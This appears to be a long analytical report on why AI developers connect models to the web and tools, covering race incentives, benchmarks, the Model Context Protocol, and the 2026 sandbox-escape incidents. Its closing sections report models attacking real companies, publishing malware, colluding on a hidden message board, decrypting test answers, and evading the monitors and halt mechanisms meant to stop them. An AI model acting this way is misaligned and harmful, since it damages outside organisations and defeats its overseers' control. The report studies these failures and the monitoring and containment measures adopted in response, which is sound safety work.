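More teams usually means more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five is unlikely to be weak. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At full enmity, they are least safe, or tied for least safe, when they know every team's capability. At lower enmity, when skill matters little, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each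 team knowing only its own.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the know-nothing case, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. That is no longer true, since developers now publish scores on the same tests, often beside their rivals' scores on the day of a release. Shao (2026) reports in *AI agents are going rogue* that Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, complained to Fortune that AI companies are "chasing shiny numbers" and will do anything to top these tests. If the model is even roughly right, public scoreboards where the top two scores are close are bad for safety, although they help customers and outside researchers.

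The model only loosely fits developers' decisions to connect their AI systems. It has a single prize and a single finish, while developers connect their systems in one release after another and can learn from small failures. It also assumes that each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. Isolating systems during training may slow developers much less than that, in which case the pressure to stop isolating them is weaker than the formulas suggest.

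### How much connection is worth

In the invented game, the incentive to connect comes entirely from the gap between earning 5 and earning 8. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for real developers. Developers do publish scores on tests of factual questions, on which search greatly improves results. The clearest example is SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI designed to have one undisputed answer each. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 38% of them correctly on its own. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of the same model built for web search got 90%.

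Tools raise scores less on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to test the limits of expert knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with search and the ability to run code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 40% without tools and 53% with them. Gains of this size can move a company past a rival in a published table, which gives it a reason to supply tools even if few customers ask such questions. But "with tools" usually means both search and code, and running code doesn't require the internet, so these gains overstate what web access alone adds.

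Some tests are close to impossible without a connection. OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, while OpenAI's deep research, which was trained specifically for long searches, scored about 52%. On this test, a connection helped little unless the model was trained to use it, so competition pushes developers to connect models during training as well as in products.

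Scores on tests that use the live web can also be misleading. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, Anthropic found that in a couple of cases the model had identified the test, located the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

Developers can test agents without the live internet, though. In WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2023, agents shop, post on forums and edit code projects on copies of websites that run on the tester's own machines. It measures many of the skills a browser agent needs without putting anyone outside at risk.

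Demand is harder to measure than scores. A study of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI published with academic economists in September 2025 found that the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. Search helps most with these messages, but many of them, such as questions about how long to boil an egg, don't need a live page.

Revenue has grown extremely fast. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $30 billion, which implied a 58% jump in March alone, and that OpenAI had reported $25 billion in February. The two companies calculate the figure differently, so the comparison is rough. Neither total shows how much comes from connected products, but Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, give a better indication. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of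 its yearly rate, then $14 billion, or about 18%. That share reflects revenue from tool use more than from web access, since a coding agent mostly needs to read files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

Customers can also switch to open-source models. In April, Fortune discussed a decision Anthropic made during a shortage of computing power, which affected how people could run agents on its models. Fortune suggested that the decision might slow the use of agents or drive people to open-source models. Ash therefore competes with these models as well as with Birch. If it restricts what customers can do with its model, some of them will download another one and connect it themselves.

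### The price of isolating alone

The game assumed that isolation is free, apart from lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a narrower point to Fortune in October 2026 about moving research teams to the data centres. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports that he compared the expense to a tax, and that his doubts were about a company that paid it alone.

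That condition matters because a tax on only one developer puts it behind its competitors, whereas a tax on all of them leaves them worse off but in the same order. Suppose isolation lowers Ash's and Birch's payoffs by 1 each. Both thresholds then rise by 1, so the two developers connect for certain when *c* is below 4 and can remain stuck connected until *c* passes 6. Each further loss from isolation raises the incident risk a developer will accept.

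An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously on X, explained why isolation is expensive. Training runs need a range of resources and tools, and thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments in which models train. If those environments are isolated, someone has to bring each new piece of software across the gap. Adler and the engineer have both worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in making isolation sound hard, but the point about thousands of researchers is specific and plausible.

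RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about the engineering. It proposes heavily partitioned sites, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and concludes that companies could build them today from proven technology. This doesn't really contradict Adler, because the proposal is for running finished models, and thousands of people aren't rebuilding the systems around a finished model every day. The sites are meant mainly for national security and emergency work, and their purpose is to stop foreign governments from stealing or tampering with the models.

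OpenAI did not have to move its researchers because it had an offline world, but meeting the new security standards still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", the company wrote. According to Fortune (2026), in August, after a two-week pause in parts of its training, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) were still on hold while work on customer-facing products continued. The company accepted delays in research but protected the products, where it could lose customers.

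### Would a developer with no rivals connect anyway?

Competition may not be the main reason developers connect their models. A company with no competitors might still give its model web search, simply because people would pay more for a chatbot that knows today's news. In that case, removing competition would not stop developers from connecting their models.

The game shows when usefulness alone explains connecting and when competition is needed. Suppose Ash has no rival and earns 5 isolated and 7 connected, the same growth that the two rivals got when both connected. It will connect whenever *c* is below 2. With Birch in the market, Ash connects for certain up to 3 and possibly up to 5. Usefulness is therefore reason enough to connect when *c* is below 2, but if Ash connects when *c* is between 2 and 5, competition is the reason. Riskier kinds of access are better evidence of competition's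 effect than web search, which nearly every developer offers, because incidents from ordinary search probably cost little enough that a company without rivals would have offered it too.

Several pieces of history favour usefulness over competition as the explanation. OpenAI trained WebGPT on the live web in 2021, before it had a chatbot to sell or a rival chatbot to beat. Hobbyists with no market share to defend connected downloaded models to their own files and accounts as soon as free software let them. Anthropic became one of the largest AI companies despite adding web search to its own app late. Its growth is hard to reconcile with a game in which the isolated developer's earnings fall from 5 to 2, although Anthropic was also earning money from companies that connected Claude themselves.

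The evidence that competition pushed developers is mainly the timing of their releases and how much risk they accepted. Google, for example, opened Bard only after Microsoft had released its chatbot. Researchers told Fortune that competition, particularly between Anthropic and OpenAI, partly explained the training and testing choices that led agents to break out of their test environments, as Shao reports. Their view has some weight because they study these companies, but it is not direct evidence of how the companies made those decisions.

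*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares governance documents, public statements and reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It reports that pressure to release quickly leaves less time for reviews, and that ethics teams can advise but lack the authority to stop a launch. However, all four companies were competing hard, and the study does not compare them with a company that had no rivals. A monopoly with impatient investors might treat its ethics team the same way.

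Better evidence is possible, and developers hold most of it. When a company launches search in one country before another, it can compare how many subscribers cancel in each. Anthropic's US-first release of web search allowed this comparison, and OpenAI could do something similar with the summer when ChatGPT had no browsing. Heavy cancellations among subscribers without search would show that rivals were drawing customers away. If subscribers stayed but asked fewer questions, that would point instead to the usefulness of search. Internal planning documents would also help, particularly if they showed a company moving up a launch date in the week after a competitor's announcement.

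Customers who face little competition themselves could also show how much users value live access. If many of their offices chose OpenAI's stored search over live search without a regulator forcing them to, users would value live access less than the rush to supply it suggests. The sample would be skewed, since the organisations that want stored search are mostly cautious already.

The most informative test so far is what happened during training in 2026, when incidents made connection look much riskier. OpenAI seems to have taken its models off the live web without waiting for its rivals, which it should not have done if competition strongly pushed developers to keep models connected during training. A company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes a model escaping from the "offline world" on 20 September, so OpenAI had replaced the live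 web with saved pages by then, before Anthropic announced its own restrictions in October. OpenAI still trains models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and run apps for users, but it believes it can teach those skills on saved pages.

This suggests that live access during training was mostly a convenience, which a developer with no rivals would also have used until it no longer seemed harmless. In products, usefulness and competition probably both play a part. Usefulness is enough to explain why chatbots search the web, and a developer with no rivals would most likely offer that too. Competition better explains why, within months of one another, companies released agents that can spend a user's money, even as they warned customers about the mistakes those agents make.

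## How shared protocols and add-ons make the practice hard to leave

Agents that spend a user's money have to connect to other companies' software. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly made these connections through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). As a result, a developer that disconnects its models now also affects thousands of outside firms that built tools for those models.

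### One connector per side

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) explained that even the best models were cut off from useful data, and that each new data source needed its own custom connection. Function calling hadn't fixed this. In the Paris weather example, the programmer of every rival application would have had to build the weather tool again. With MCP, the weather company can build it once, and any application that supports the standard can use it.

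Suppose there are 10 AI applications and 500 tools. Connecting each application to each tool separately takes 10 × 500 = 5,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one connector, so the total is 10 + 500 = 510. Adding an eleventh application would then take one more connector instead of 500.

@IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on a Japanese technology site, presents this sum as an idealisation, and the sum probably overstates the saving. Nobody would have written all 5,000 connectors, because most pairs of application and tool wouldn't have justified the work. The standard's larger effect is to create connections that nobody would otherwise have built. It also helps newcomers, because somebody running a downloaded open-weight model can write one client and reach the same 500 tools as OpenAI. Those tools would still be available if OpenAI stopped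 using them.

### What passes between client and server

The Model Context Protocol specification describes three main parts. The host is the AI application, such as the Claude desktop app. Inside it, a connector called a client communicates with a server, the program that offers the tools. The server may run in a distant data centre, or it may be a small program on the user's own laptop that gives the model access to files there.

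Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, also gives a weather example. The client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a list with one tool, giving its name ("get_weather"), a description in plain English, and the input it requires, which is a city name or zip code. The host shows this to the model, and the exchange then runs as in the Paris example, except that the client passes the model's call to the server, which looks up the weather. If a server needs more information, it can reply with a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

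The designers intended tools to be "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own judgement. A server may change its list of tools, so a user could approve a weather service in March and find in April that it also has a tool for sending email. The specification recommends but does not require that the server announce the change, and only to clients that have asked for such notices.

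### What the specification requires

The specification follows an internet convention in which MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD a recommendation, and the words bind only when they are in capitals. Its main provisions on consent and security are these:

| Provision | Strength |
|---|---|
| Servers check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs | MUST |
| Clients distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave, unless they trust the server | MUST |
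| A person can refuse a tool call | SHOULD |
| The application shows the inputs and asks before a sensitive operation | SHOULD |
| The server checks what the caller has permission to do (authorisation) | OPTIONAL |

The last row comes from a separate Model Context Protocol page on authorisation and is in some tension with the first. The specification's overview also says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" there is in lower case, so it isn't binding. The maintainers concede that the protocol "cannot enforce" such principles. It governs the messages between client and server, which look the same whether or not a person approved them.

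Application makers have used this freedom. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 91% kept some record of what their tools did, and 77% let the user switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37% asked for approval before running a tool. One chat application, NextChat, logged the model's request but passed it straight to the tool. The study covered only public code, so its results may not apply to closed products such as ChatGPT.

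According to Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers in May 2026, and about 41% offered tools without checking who was calling. That percentage doesn't separate servers where this is harmless, such as a public weather service, from those where it is alarming, such as a customer database.

### From Anthropic's project to common property

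OpenAI announced its support for MCP in March 2025, four months after the launch, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business followed, according to AI Central's newsletter article *MCP*. The article argues that rivals could adopt MCP cheaply because Anthropic charged no fees and attached no conditions, and that doing so cancelled any advantage Anthropic might have gained from it. Web search spread the same way, with companies adopting it because it was useful and because a rival had it.

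On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. The new body's founding contributions came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By then, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic said the project's existing maintainers would keep running it under the same rules.

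The Agentic AI Foundation is neutral between vendors, but its main funders all have an interest in agents. The Stack reported that eight companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. The foundation had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*.

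The transfer matters for reversal because Anthropic could drop MCP from its own products tomorrow, but it couldn't withdraw the standard from anyone else.

### How many tools, and what they do

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that MCP's software kits, the ready-made code for building clients and servers, were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier. These downloads don't each represent a separate user, because automated systems often download the same package again each time they rebuild a program. Actual use has also grown quickly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP more than doubled in August, to 98 times their January level, though a multiple that large usually means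 that January's level was low.

The largest census of servers, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), collected 368,754 listings from 17 online marketplaces and, after removing duplicates, found 124,267 distinct servers offering about 1.33 million tools. Many of these servers may not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that most published servers can't simply be launched, and cites a project that used AI agents to try to repair 64,611 of them and got 37,288 running well enough to test.

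Use is also concentrated in a few servers. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a tracker that mostly follows the official registry, listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026 and could measure installations for 24,806 of them. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of measured installations.

Studies disagree about what the tools are for. Tang and colleagues put 85% outside software development. Stein (2026) classed 67% as software and IT work in *How are AI agents used?*, a study of 177,436 tools published up to February 2026, and found that those tools dominated downloads. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because Tang and colleagues count computing infrastructure, data and the web as separate from software development. Stein also used a smaller and earlier sample.

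Stein's more important finding is that downloads have shifted toward tools that let an agent act. The study used a language model to sort tools into those that read (searching for tickets), those that reason (a calculator) and those that act (sending cryptocurrency). Human checkers agreed with its labels about four times in five. Only 36% of the published tools act, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

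The download shares are rough because Stein could measure downloads for only about a fifth of the servers, and had to count each download as one use of every tool on the server. But the rise is large enough that the direction is probably right. The add-ons people install have moved from looking things up to changing them, which raises both the harm an agent can do and the amount of work that would stop without the tools.

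### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed how a technology can win and keep a market without being the better choice. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each adopter prefers one of them, but also benefits from every earlier adopter of the one they choose, because popular technologies attract improvements, accessories and people who know how to use them. Economists call this increasing returns.

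Suppose an adopter prefers B by a margin *d* and gains *s* from each earlier adopter of the option it picks. If *a* others have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, then A is worth *s* × *a* to it and B is worth *d* + *s* × *b*. It picks A when A's lead, *a* − *b*, is more than *d*/*s*.

Now let A be a connected AI system and B an isolated one, with invented numbers. A hospital group values isolation at an extra $60,000 a year, because a leak of patient records would be a catastrophe. Each other organisation that makes the same choice is worth $2,000 a year to it, since suppliers build more for a larger market. So *d*/*s* is 30, and the group will connect if connected organisations outnumber isolated ones by more than 30. If 66 have connected and 34 have isolated, the lead is 32, which is worth $64,000. The group connects for a net gain of $4,000, although it still thinks isolation is the better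 design.

Suppose other organisations prefer connection by $20,000 and give it up only if isolation leads by more than 10 organisations. If the two kinds arrive equally often and in random order, the lead rises and falls until it passes one of these limits, and from then on everybody makes the same choice. Starting from zero, the order of arrival leads everybody to choose connection about 26% of the time (11 chances in 42), even though isolation would be worth $20,000 more to the average organisation. The real order of arrival wasn't random, because the enthusiasts for connection came first.

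The same arithmetic shows how hard the result would be to undo. Suppose 350 organisations have connected and 50 have isolated. The lead of 300 is worth $600,000, so a hospital that isolates alone is $540,000 worse off. It would switch by itself only if an incident made isolation ten times as valuable to it. But if 136 of the connected organisations, fewer than half, switched at once, the lead would drop to 28 and the next hospital would isolate without any further push.

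Lock-in is weaker in practice than in the model, for several reasons. The ten-thousandth connector adds much less than the tenth, so *s* shrinks as the market grows, and an organisation with a strong enough reason to isolate will never switch. Isolated users also get some of the benefit, because an MCP server can run on the user's own machine. A hospital, for example, could let a model search its patient records through MCP without an internet connection. The standard therefore makes it harder to stop giving models tools than to stop giving them live internet access.

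The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that harmful lock-in is rare, because when a standard leaves its users worse off, anyone who can organise a move to a better one can profit. This is a good objection when users bear the harm, but it is weaker here because some of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, and suppliers earn nothing by preventing it.

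### Who would pay for withdrawal

In Arthur's model, adopters choose only once. A company that wants to leave also has to give up what it has already built around the connection, and who bears that loss varies.

If a developer took tools away from models trained to use them, its customers would be harmed most. The developer can't recover the money it spent on that training either way, but its product would get worse. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents on computer tasks with and without MCP tools, and found that the tools improved accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. A developer that withdrew tools would therefore lose some customers, unless its rivals withdrew them too.

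Companies that have reorganised their work around agents would lose time if they gave up the tools. Pinterest estimates that its staff use MCP tools about 66,000 times a month and save about 7,000 hours, as @IT reports. That is a little over six minutes per use, which is believable, although Pinterest is assessing its own project. The total equals the monthly hours of more than 40 full-time employees. Without the tools, Pinterest would have to hire people, move them from other work or leave some work undone.

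This kind of dependence is deepening. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (24 November 2026) introduced servers that supply instructions along with their tools. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, a Spanish-language news report, explains that these can include step-by-step procedures specific to one customer's account. A firm that once kept such a procedure in a staff manual may in future have it only on a supplier's server, written for an agent. The report adds that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how anyone reviews these instructions.

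Websites and software makers that rebuilt their services for agents would lose more in traffic than in investment if the practice ended. Agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, its director of AI strategy said in Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the standard's July release. The makers of the 3D program Blender and the video editor DaVinci Resolve have added official MCP servers. Writing the code often takes little work. AI Central estimates that a competent developer can get a server working in an afternoon, and Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026. Large services have done more work, such as GitHub, which rebuilt its login process for the July version.

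Ten servers account for about two-thirds of the measured installations, so the losses would probably fall mostly on the owners of a few heavily used services. Thousands of hobby projects could disappear with little notice.

Withdrawing one tool is much easier than withdrawing a capability. Tang and colleagues found at least one alternative for 98.5% of tools, including 18 different tools that send email through Gmail. A company can therefore easily replace an unsafe email tool, but a regulator couldn't stop agents from sending email by removing one tool, because the other 17 would remain. However, nearly a quarter of the capabilities the study identified depend on a single tool, and withdrawing that tool would remove the capability immediately.

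### The standard as a point of control

A shared standard also gives people who want to limit agents one place to do it. Because MCP requests all have the same form, a company that wants to stop its agents from deleting files can inspect every request at one checkpoint, rather than search 5,000 separate connectors for the ones that can delete files.

The July 2026 version made such checkpoints easier to build. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every request sent over the web to include its type and the tool's name in its header, which network equipment can read without opening the rest of the message. A company can put a gateway between its agents and the outside world that allows "search" and blocks "send_email". GitHub already uses these headers for logging and for detecting leaked passwords and keys, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A tool's designer can also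 copy particular inputs into the header. If a payment service included the payment amount, a gateway could block payments above a set limit.

Diario TI reports that administrators can now approve a server once for everyone in a company, which suggests that they could also remove it centrally.

The service being called can also impose limits. A server can now pause a call and require the user's confirmation before it spends money or deletes data, and GitHub and the database company Supabase have both built this in. This partly makes up for applications that never ask for approval, but it works only if the application puts the question to a person and doesn't let the model answer it.

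Changing the software kits may be the most effective way to change the practice. Majeed and colleagues found that 81% of applications used an official kit. If the maintainers added an approval step and left it on by default, most applications would inherit it at their next update. Developers could remove the step because the code is open, but they would have to choose to do so. The foundation also brings Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft into one organisation, which could provide the reassurance that Ash and Birch lacked. They probably would not use it that way, since members joined to help agents spread.

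The maintainers also adopted a policy in July that requires at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. This protects companies that rely on the feature, but it would make changing the standard a slow way to respond to an emergency.

Control through the protocol works best on narrow tools. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear risks, while a browser tool can download either a needed file or malware. For a gateway that reads only headers, the header would read "browser_click" in both cases. General-purpose tools are gaining share, so such gateways are becoming less informative even as they become easier to build. They also miss some traffic. The header rule applies to requests sent over the web, not to a server running on the same laptop as the application, and an agent that can run shell commands may not need MCP to reach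 a website.

These controls therefore suit products, and to some extent the agents that developers' own staff use, where someone has chosen a list of tools to enforce. They offer little protection against a containment failure. For example, blocking a tool by name would not have closed the gaps that OpenAI's testing agents found in its training environment, because those gaps were in supporting services such as logging.

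## Why OpenAI and Anthropic cut live internet access from training and testing in 2026

OpenAI sent agents to look for those gaps because its models had already got out twice, from a test in July 2026 and from a training run in September. Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. Within about three months of the first disclosure, both companies had cut live internet access.

### What the models did, and how long it took to notice

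The July case was the largest. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, and it ran them without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they got out and reached the live systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI hasn't named. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had said the agents were trying to get the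 test answers. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic halted its own cybersecurity evaluations and began searching their records. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

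Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs, reaching a database that held several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5, a cyber-capable model, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest of these attacks was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

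In a fourth, earlier case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, which Anthropic discovered in August. Anthropic explained on 9 September that its July search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a batch of runs with internet access, and that staff found the batch while assembling records to share with METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

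That result is only partly reassuring because Claude was checking Claude. In a separate trial, Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the Mythos 5 transcript. Based on that reasoning, the monitors treated the environment as simulated, so they would have missed the software-package attack.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live web, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an unsealed sandbox was not to blame. According to a headline carried by Constellation Research, Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks in a total of 19 instances.

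OpenAI's models also gained access to websites of Australian government agencies during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that OpenAI had responded inadequately, according to The Geek, a Russian technology site. Since July, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents, according to Reuters, as cited in Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Most of those cases have not been described individually in public.

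The 20 September case seems to have done almost no damage, but it still alarmed OpenAI. OpenAI had set an internal research model to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool turned up nothing useful, so the model found a misconfigured network service that let messages out and used it to question a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes. The mechanism that should then have ended the run failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Diario TI adds that a person had started looking at the alert soon after it came in, and that the run was eventually shut down manually.

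On 9 October, Anthropic described some milder cases, including some on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. One model hit an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, found a flaw in the tool and ran commands on the university's server. Another submitted a police tip form full of invented information, which was flagged as spam and went no further. Others got around charges for public records or limits in the web tools Anthropic had supplied. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world effects minimal. Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, not from tests.

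Over the year, the time between an incident and its discovery fell from seven months (January to August) to 15 minutes. But until September, developers mostly learned what their models had done by reading old records. In September, the run continued despite a prompt alert.

### What each company cut

The companies made four main decisions, which differ in scope and in how clearly the company stated its conditions for restoring access.

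| Decision | What the company cut | What stayed connected | Condition for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | Products | Each piece of work passes its own review |
| Anthropic, August | Internet access in cybersecurity tests, by default, at outside partners as well | The link to the model itself, and some tests that need the web | For those tests, a reliable way to detect and halt a run that leaves its limits |
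| Anthropic, 9 October | Live access across all internal evaluations | Products | Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable |
| OpenAI, announced 23 October | Live access in frontier training and most evaluation | Products, staff agents, and a few links for running and monitoring experiments | Better safeguards "justify broader internet access" |

None of the conditions includes a number, a date or an outside judge. OpenAI's is especially open-ended. The company based its decision on the state of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet infrastructure security, but didn't say how much any of them would have to improve, as Engadget noted. OpenAI can work on alignment and monitoring itself, but the security of the internet depends on thousands of other organisations patching their software.

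### OpenAI's pauses, and the price of monitoring

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code fairly quickly after the July shutdown, then gone through the remaining work item by item. Meanwhile, on 7 August, the company had concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI slowed the model's development and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work on Astra that it judged to fall short of its new security controls.

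The August restrictions were a response both to the hole OpenAI's models had used in July and to the risk that a more capable model, which was coming, might find holes nobody knew about. If OpenAI had only wanted to fix the July hole, it could have stopped after patching it.

In mid-August many Astra tasks were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which was sensible but meant that researchers studying ordinary capabilities waited longest.

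The company extended its monitoring at the same time. Before July it had concentrated on its highest-risk runs and did not watch every run that used tools. The new system works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or a piece of one.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to slower AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, any reasoning it has written down and the whole sequence of events.
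3. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
4. When the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff on the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as the models they monitor use to produce output. The estimate leaves out the very large amount of computing used to adjust models during training, so monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing than this figure suggests. OpenAI also says the figure varies a great deal from one kind of work to another.

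The September case tested the system in practice about a month later. The monitors flagged the model in half the target time, but the run then continued for about two and a half hours, five times as long as OpenAI had allowed for its staff to rule out a false alarm. More computing power would not have fixed the delay, because the alert was correct but neither a person nor an automated system acted on it promptly to stop the run.

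### Anthropic's two steps

Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests because the summer's worst cases had happened there. Its August rules for itself and its partners require a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and a check of that setup before every test. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, because Anthropic had found that agents look for other routes when the intended target is offline or the task is impossible. Anthropic also wanted partners to give models instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing their surroundings ("You do not have internet access"), since a false description had helped mislead Claude.

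The October decision went further because the new cases arose outside hacking exercises. A model filling in forms or looking up records for an ordinary test could also affect real websites. Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations, moved others offline, and changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In tests, the updated tools blocked all the reported cases, though known cases are easier to block than new ones.

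The disruption at Anthropic is harder to total because the largest part came before the incidents. In April its security team led a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the July discoveries, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, as well as its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has not published an estimate of what the October restriction costs.

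Anthropic called its October measure a restriction on evaluations. For training, it did not announce an end to live access, only the removal or repair of environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. OpenAI's October decision is therefore the bigger change.

### Building an offline world

After the September case, OpenAI paused its frontier training and evaluation for eleven days, resuming on 1 October. It has abandoned the training of the model that got out. By then it had replaced the live web with a stored copy, so its 23 October announcement was mostly a policy of keeping models on the stored copy, with stronger containment.

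Models inside the isolated environment can exchange messages only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. The layers around it include restricted containers, virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), filters on network traffic and systems that halt a run. These measures fall short of a full air gap, which Adler doubted was worth the expense for one company acting alone.

Unlike live internet access, saved pages can leave a model with no permitted way to finish a task, because a page it needs may be missing. The September model left its environment at such a point, after its search had failed, which fits what Anthropic found about impossible exercises. Developers who build offline environments therefore have to check that models can complete each task from the saved material. Otherwise, models will keep being rewarded for looking elsewhere.

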